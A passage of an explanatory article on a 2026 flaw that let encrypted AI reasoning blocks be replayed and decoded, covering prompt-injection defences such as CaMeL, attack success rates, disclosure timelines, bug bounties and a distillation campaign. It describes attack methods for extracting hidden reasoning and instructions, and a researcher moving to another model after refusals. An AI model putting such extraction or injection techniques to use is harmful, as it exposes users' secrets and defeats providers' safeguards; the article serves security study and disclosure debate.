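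Other measures probably account for the difference. Anthropic mentions restrictions on moving reasoning to less capable models with weaker safeguards, and better classifiers for detecting distillation. A classifier can stop a known attack quickly without changing how the API works for honest customers. But an attacker may get past it by changing the wording, which can't make a mismatched tag match.

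The conversation check also exempts older accounts on some models. On Fable 5.1, the server records a mismatch from such an account but doesn't act on it by default, according to Anthropic. The company started enforcement with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. The exemption spares established customers sudden errors but also gives distillers a reason to obtain older accounts. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 don't exempt older accounts.

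### Teaching models to refuse, and filtering what they read and write

Once a trace is properly in a model's context, its secrecy depends on the model refusing to repeat it and on filters that catch attempts to extract it. Panfilov and colleagues recommend training models specifically to recognise requests to copy out hidden reasoning. Anthropic lists six models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 but not Haiku 5.5, on which such a request may end in a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction".

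Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for these refusals even when they come before any output, so attackers now pay for failed attempts. The company says it made this change for categories in which it sees few false positives, but it doesn't publish the filter's error rate or say how many attacks the filter misses.

Prompt injection in general is harder to filter. The attacker's text can look like ordinary work, as it did in EchoLeak, and an output filter can miss a secret that the model has reworded.

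In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special prompts, extra training and filters. They adapted their attacks to each defence instead of relying on a fixed list of known ones. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

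Those attackers had more time and feedback than many real ones would, so the defences can still reduce harm by stopping common attacks. But the results show that a low success rate against old attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against someone who has studied it.

The number of attempts matters as well. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of strong prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the expected rates would be:

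1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38%

1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured rate for 100 attempts is much lower than 99%, so attacks probably failed almost every time in some test situations and succeeded quickly in others. These rates don't describe the several newer Opus models Anthropic has since released. But any model with a small failure rate is at greater risk when an attacker can send the same trick to thousands of inboxes.

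### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Designers can also assume that a model will follow malicious instructions, and build the system around it to limit the consequences. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with CaMeL, which separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text.

Take the earlier example of the employee who wants a summary of the week's messages about a supplier, and suppose the assistant should also email it to their manager. This time, the attacker's message asks the assistant to send the contract price to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

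1. A planning model receives only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the messages, has them summarised and emails the result to the manager.
2. A separate reading model receives the messages and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything even if it follows the attacker's instruction.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it.
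4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against the company's rules. The summary contains private information, but the manager may receive it, so the email goes out.

The attacker can't add a recipient because the planning model never reads the attacker's message. If a task requires an address from an email, the label shows that the address came from outside, and the software can block the outgoing message or ask the employee to approve it.

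Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as managing email, banking and travel bookings. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence, but it can guarantee that its rules hold whatever the attacker writes.

CaMeL's guarantee covers only what the rules cover. An attacker could still get the reading model to write a misleading summary. Somebody has to write the rules, and employees may stop reading approval requests if they receive too many. The design is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever this email asks", since the employee wants the email's contents to determine what happens. CaMeL also doesn't stop a user from extracting the developer instructions, because the user's request goes straight to the planning model.

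Providers can apply the same idea to a single tool. Since 7 October 2026, the web-fetching tool in one of Anthropic's agent services has opened only addresses that have already appeared in places such as a user's message, a search result or a page it fetched earlier. An address that appears only in the model's own output doesn't count, so if an attacker gets the model to put a contract price into a new web address, the tool won't open it.

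The tool also refuses genuine addresses that appear only in an attached document or another tool's output, until the user sends them in a message. An attacker may still be able to extract a little information through the model's choice between permitted addresses, and the rule doesn't cover other tools that can send data. Companies can also restrict the tool to certain domains, and for this service Anthropic applies the restriction to redirects. EchoLeak and SearchLeak showed that a list of permitted domains is only as safe as the services on it.

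Other measures make a leaked secret less useful. In November 2026, Anthropic began testing a setting that lets an organisation refuse requests from network addresses it hasn't approved. With this setting on, someone who finds the organisation's API key in a published log can't use it from their own computer.

### Should providers hide the reasoning at all?

All the defences against replay assume that the provider should keep the reasoning secret. Panfilov and colleagues question that assumption and find evidence on both sides.

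Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. It says distillers work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. A model trained on Claude's reasoning can gain some of its abilities without the safeguards against misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development. This gives the public a reason to care about distillation, but a weaker one if distillers can learn nearly as much from the answers alone. The experiments with guessed reasoning suggest that hiding the traces slows distillers down but doesn't stop them.

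Traces can also expose information that belongs to somebody else. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers who use its open models not to show raw reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions. Developers can still read those traces themselves, and OpenAI presents this as useful for analysis and safety research. They can't read the raw traces of OpenAI's commercial models.

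Privacy is the first argument against hiding the reasoning. Better context binding protects users from strangers, but users still can't check their own traces for secrets or see how the model used their personal details. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers at least tell users when a hidden trace contains personal information. Providers could do this without revealing the reasoning, although automatic detectors would miss some cases.

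Readable summaries are meant to give users some insight, but Panfilov and colleagues argue that the mismatches they found make summaries less useful for overseeing models. More accurate summaries would help users, but would probably also help distillers, because the method for guessing hidden reasoning uses the summaries as evidence. A provider that wants to prevent distillation therefore has a reason to limit how informative its summaries are.

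Outside researchers also lose access. The replay attack briefly let them see how commercial models reasoned about their own alignment or about the program grading their work. Panfilov and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a wider community could notice problems that a few people inside each company miss. But publishing traces might also make them less informative. A company whose customers read every trace would have a motive to train the model to write presentable ones, and that training could hide the signs researchers want to find.

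Some of this disagreement comes from treating secrecy and authentication as one feature. A provider could return the trace in readable form with a tag that detects changes. Customers could then check the trace for secrets before publishing a log, and attackers still couldn't forge reasoning. A customer who found a password would have to remove the whole trace, because editing the password out would invalidate the tag. This would solve much of the privacy problem, but it would also give distillers readable reasoning to train on.

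As a compromise, Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of models that are no longer at the frontier. Distillers would gain less from those traces, and researchers could study real ones. Showing the reasoning only for new requests would be safest. If a provider also made old encrypted blocks readable, anyone could read the passwords and personal details in logs that people have already published.

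## What happens when outside researchers report such a flaw?

Outside researchers told AI companies twice in 2026 that reasoning blocks worked outside the conversations they came from. The first report, in May, had no effect that a second group could detect when it tested the same companies in early July. The attack stopped working within weeks of the second report. Both times, the researchers used coordinated disclosure, which means privately reporting a flaw to those who can fix it before making it public. The two reports differed mainly in how much harm the researchers could demonstrate.

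### From private report to publication

For ordinary software, coordinated disclosure usually goes like this:

1. The researcher privately sends the company a description of the flaw, the steps that trigger it and the damage an attacker could do.
2. The company's engineers follow those steps. If they get the same result, they accept the report and judge how serious the flaw is. If they don't, they ask for more evidence or close the report.
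3. The company writes and tests a fix while the researcher keeps quiet, usually until an agreed date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days.
4. The company releases the fix, and one or both sides publish an account of the flaw. It usually gets a number in the public CVE catalogue, so that people can look up whether their version of the software is affected.
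5. The company credits the researcher by name and may pay a reward, called a bug bounty.

A hosted model runs only on the provider's servers, so the provider can fix a flaw for every customer at once, leaving no old versions for attackers to target. But it can also do this without telling anyone. An outsider who finds that an attack has stopped working can't easily tell whether the provider redesigned the block format, retrained a model or added a filter for one wording.

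Reproducing the flaw is also harder, because a model's replies vary. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A report on a model is much more useful if it includes a script and the number of successes and failures, because a flaw may show up only occasionally. Suppose a replayed block visibly affects one reply in 20. An engineer who tries ten times has only a 40% chance of seeing the effect, and would need 59 attempts to raise that to 95%. Testing a fix has the same problem: if an attack still worked one time in 100, there would be a more than 50% chance that all 59 attempts would fail.

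Flaws in hosted services often have no public CVE number, because the CVE catalogue developed around software that customers install and update themselves. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would assign numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to take any action, and EchoLeak received one the following year. The blog post by Panfilov and colleagues announcing the replay attack doesn't include a CVE number.

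Without a number, people have to rely on less careful records. One is *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its AI-generated summary puts the count of exposed private items in the thousands, but the researchers counted 912, including those from benchmarks.

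### Green's report and the two replies

Matthew Green, the cryptographer who first replayed blocks between accounts, reported his replay and side-channel results through OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounty programmes. By his account in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, OpenAI said his report could not be reproduced. He sent the company his scripts, but too late. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications in replays or side channels, though it might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful. Green took these replies as permission to publish, and did so on 29 May.

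Later accounts merge the two replies. Panfilov and colleagues write that, according to Green, "the providers" did not acknowledge any security implications. That was Anthropic's answer, but OpenAI had questioned whether the effect existed. The difference matters because a researcher should give better instructions to a company that can't reproduce a flaw, but an example of harm to one that sees no harm in it.

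OpenAI's reply is understandable. Green had found that most replayed blocks had no visible effect, so engineers without his scripts could have tried several and seen nothing.

Anthropic's reply was also defensible at the time. Green had not found a way to read a block, and he called the decision reasonable, except that it relied on application developers to be careful. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, though he couldn't say what harm would follow if they didn't. The second group found that harm within weeks. A company that waits for proof of harm avoids breaking its customers' software over a flaw that may never matter, but it leaves others to find out whether the flaw is harmful.

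The providers' safeguards against misuse also hindered the research. Green ran so many tests with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that it stopped and required him to upload pictures of his driving licence. When he later tried to extract the models' own instructions, Codex and Claude Code both refused to help, even after the identity check. He then switched to Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6, as an attacker could have done, and it did not refuse.

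### The second report

Unlike Green, Panfilov and colleagues had a repeatable way to read the blocks. They sent full technical details and the first results of their scan of public logs to the model providers, and also to Microsoft and Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts some of the datasets in which they found reasoning blocks. They don't explain why they included Microsoft, but it owns GitHub, where they found more blocks.

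The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reported in August that the companies had learned of the flaw in July. Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July and published on 10 August, so the companies took less than six weeks to block the attack. All of them acknowledged the researchers' report, and the researchers then found that the same attacks no longer worked. In their blog post, the researchers take the quick response as proof that the flaw was critical.

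It was harder to warn the people whose passwords and keys were in the logs. Panfilov and colleagues had deleted the recovered secrets after counting them, so they no longer had the keys to show to their owners. They describe giving their findings to platforms and providers to help them reduce the immediate risks, but don't mention contacting individual owners. Many owners could probably learn only from the published research that they needed new credentials.

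### What remains disputed

According to Assodigitale, an Italian news site that lists WIRED among its sources, Panfilov said that some reasoning traces could still be extracted after the fixes and that removing the risk entirely would require a structural change to how the APIs work. The first claim appears to conflict with his group's statement that the attacks had stopped working. Both can be true if he meant other methods, such as persuading a model to reveal its reasoning in the original conversation, which the checks on replayed blocks don't prevent. Assodigitale does not identify the method or the traces. The group's blog post describes the vulnerability only as "largely" mitigated.

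Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesman, told reporters that the company had "begun building short-term mitigations for the replay behaviors described in the report", according to The Indian Express. That sounds like unfinished work, although Panfilov and colleagues had already found the attack blocked. Anthropic may have stopped it with quick measures while preparing larger changes. For some models, for example, its check on the messages before a block applies only to accounts created since 31 August.

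According to Assodigitale, Aciman also said that the research had not recovered encryption keys, reached Anthropic's infrastructure or obtained personal data from its systems. The paper doesn't contradict this. The attackers didn't need the key because the provider's own server decrypted the blocks for them, and the personal data came from logs that users had published. But the statement doesn't address the main problem for those users, that anyone with an ordinary account could extract their passwords from the blocks.

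Google and OpenAI did not comment in August, according to Assodigitale, so the main public evidence that all three companies had fixed the flaw was the researchers' failed attempts to reproduce it. Even a few failures are strong evidence for Haiku 4.5, which had revealed Claude's traces in response to one fixed request. They would be weaker evidence for GPT-5.6 Luna, where extraction had often taken many attempts before the fix.

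### Misuse before publication

OpenAI published its own account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. It describes an organised attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, with the earliest observed activity in the first week of July. OpenAI says the operators got the reasoning by manipulating interactions with the models, without breaking its encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. This fits the replay attack, but it would also fit persuading a model to reveal its own reasoning.

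Downing (2026) reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts before cutting them off. That averages four requests per account, so a system that looks for heavy use by individual accounts could easily have missed them. Downing adds that OpenAI confirmed the attack paths researchers had found and still had work to do on its defences. Anthropic also reported replay attacks in September, according to Downing.

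The link to Moonshot AI is OpenAI's own assessment, based on records that outsiders can't inspect. That assessment is more direct evidence of attempted theft than the similarities between Kimi-K3's answers and Claude's, but it concerns OpenAI's models and doesn't show what, if anything, Moonshot AI trained on the results.

The campaign had begun by the time Panfilov and colleagues were testing their attack, over a month before they published it. So their paper can't have given the operators the idea, though Green's post of 29 May could have.

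### Three earlier cases

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted information from models themselves instead of from their context. Some APIs let customers raise or lower the model's score for a chosen token and see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The researchers combined these two features to calculate the final-layer weights of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

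The researchers got OpenAI's approval before taking the weights, checked the results with the company, and then deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they left the width of a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, out of the paper. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

The table compares this case with EchoLeak, Whisper Leak and the two reports about reasoning blocks.

| Case | Private report | Fix | Publication | What changed |
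|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights extracted through an API | Before publication | Before publication | March 2024 | OpenAI and Google altered their APIs |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 | Microsoft patched Copilot |
| Whisper Leak | Before publication | By publication at some companies | November 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft added random-length text to streamed replies |
| Green's replays | May 2026 | Still open in early July | 29 May 2026 | Nothing that later tests detected |
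| Replay into decoder models | July 2026 | By 10 August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | Providers checked reasoning blocks more strictly |

Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, while three companies blocked the decoder attack in less than six weeks. EchoLeak passed through an email filter, a search system, the display of replies and a Teams service, each with legitimate uses to preserve, so the longer time doesn't mean that Microsoft was careless. Providers could stop the decoder attack quickly by rejecting certain requests, then work on a more thorough fix.

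Closing a report doesn't always remove the underlying weakness. A year after EchoLeak, the SearchLeak attack stole data from Copilot through a different Microsoft service. Both attacks relied on the model following an attacker's instructions with the victim's permissions.

No single company could fix Whisper Leak for everyone, because each service that streams its replies has to decide for itself whether to add protection. When Microsoft published the research, it named itself, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI as companies that had added protections. Users of other services were left with a public attack that their provider might not have fixed, which is the situation coordinated disclosure is supposed to avoid.

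### What bug bounties pay for

Bounty programmes influence which flaws people look for and how companies handle their reports. OpenAI's first programme, opened in April 2023, excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content of model outputs. In March 2026 it added a safety bounty that covers two kinds of leak. One is third-party prompt injection that makes a user's agent reveal sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. The other is model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning.

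The decoder attack appears to fit the second category. Green's replays fit it less clearly, because he couldn't get a model to write out the reasoning. He did try for bounties on his findings and remarks that nobody will win a large one for them.

Because an injection must work half the time to qualify, the company doesn't have to investigate flukes. However, this requirement also excludes attacks that usually fail but do serious damage when repeated, such as the theft of social security numbers through three agents.

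Google opened a separate bounty program for AI products in October 2025. It pays for reports of attacks that steal sensitive data or make a product take harmful actions. Google treats reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections that only affect what the model writes as ordinary user feedback.

Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat its protections against a range of dangerous questions. Replay is a different problem, and a company with a generous jailbreak programme can still have no obvious place to report a flaw that combines an API design, a model's training and other people's published logs.

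### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers testing the replay attack have to do much the same things as an attacker, sending blocks where they don't belong and asking for reasoning the provider wants to hide. Providers' terms of service commonly prohibit this kind of extraction, and an automated system may close the researcher's account before anybody reads the report.

In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind private companies, which can still sue researchers or close their accounts. It also concerns security flaws, and it's unclear how far that term covers a model revealing its instructions or giving a dangerous answer. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative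 AI. It found that many of the researchers' difficulties came from other sources, such as terms of service.

Companies can promise not to take action against researchers who follow certain rules, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard version for AI research in January 2026. But a provider can make promises only for itself, and it can't waive the privacy rights of the strangers whose names, addresses and passwords were in the blocks that Panfilov and colleagues decoded. This is a good reason for researchers to test first on blocks they have made with invented secrets. The scan of public logs was still valuable, because tests with invented secrets couldn't have shown that real ones were exposed.

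*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) recommends three changes to the way people report flaws in general-purpose AI:

- Researchers should use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Providers should accept reports on a wide range of flaws, including safety problems, and give researchers legal protection.
- A coordination centre should pass each report to every company that might be affected.

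In May 2026, a standard form that asked for scripts could have led Green to send his to OpenAI with his first message. A programme with a wider scope might have let Anthropic record a design weakness before anyone had proved harm. Green tested and notified only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's reasoning blocks could be replayed in the same way. A coordination centre might have warned Google about two months before Panfilov and colleagues did.

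Wider programmes also attract more bad reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports written with AI. Reports about models are especially slow to check if each one requires dozens of attempts. Asking for a script and a success rate would help, but would also turn away some people who noticed a real problem by accident.

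### Should researchers publish the details?

Panfilov and colleagues had a strong case for publishing. People who had shared logs needed to know that the encrypted parts might contain their passwords, and they wouldn't have learned this from a private report to Anthropic or Google. Publication also let customers ask what their providers had changed. The attack no longer worked by then, so readers couldn't simply copy it.

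The paper still posed some risk. Criminals could learn from it that old logs were worth keeping in case someone found another way to decode them, and distillers could learn why a company's weakest model might be the best place to attack.

Green's decision is harder to judge, because replaying blocks still worked when he described the flaw and invited others to investigate it further. But he had told both companies, and neither planned to change its API. The researchers who got the flaw fixed were among those who accepted his invitation.

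The operators of the July campaign might also have read the post, or they could have found the flaw themselves, since providers tell every customer in their documentation to store the blocks and send them back. After the August paper, many other researchers shared reports of similar techniques, according to the group's blog post. If so many people could find the idea, keeping Green's post private might have delayed the fix more than the misuse.

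Researchers can also explain a flaw without publishing the exact text of an attack. Withholding the text is more important for prompt injection, because text that one company has learned to block may still work on another company's model. It would have made little difference for the replay attack once servers rejected the blocks.
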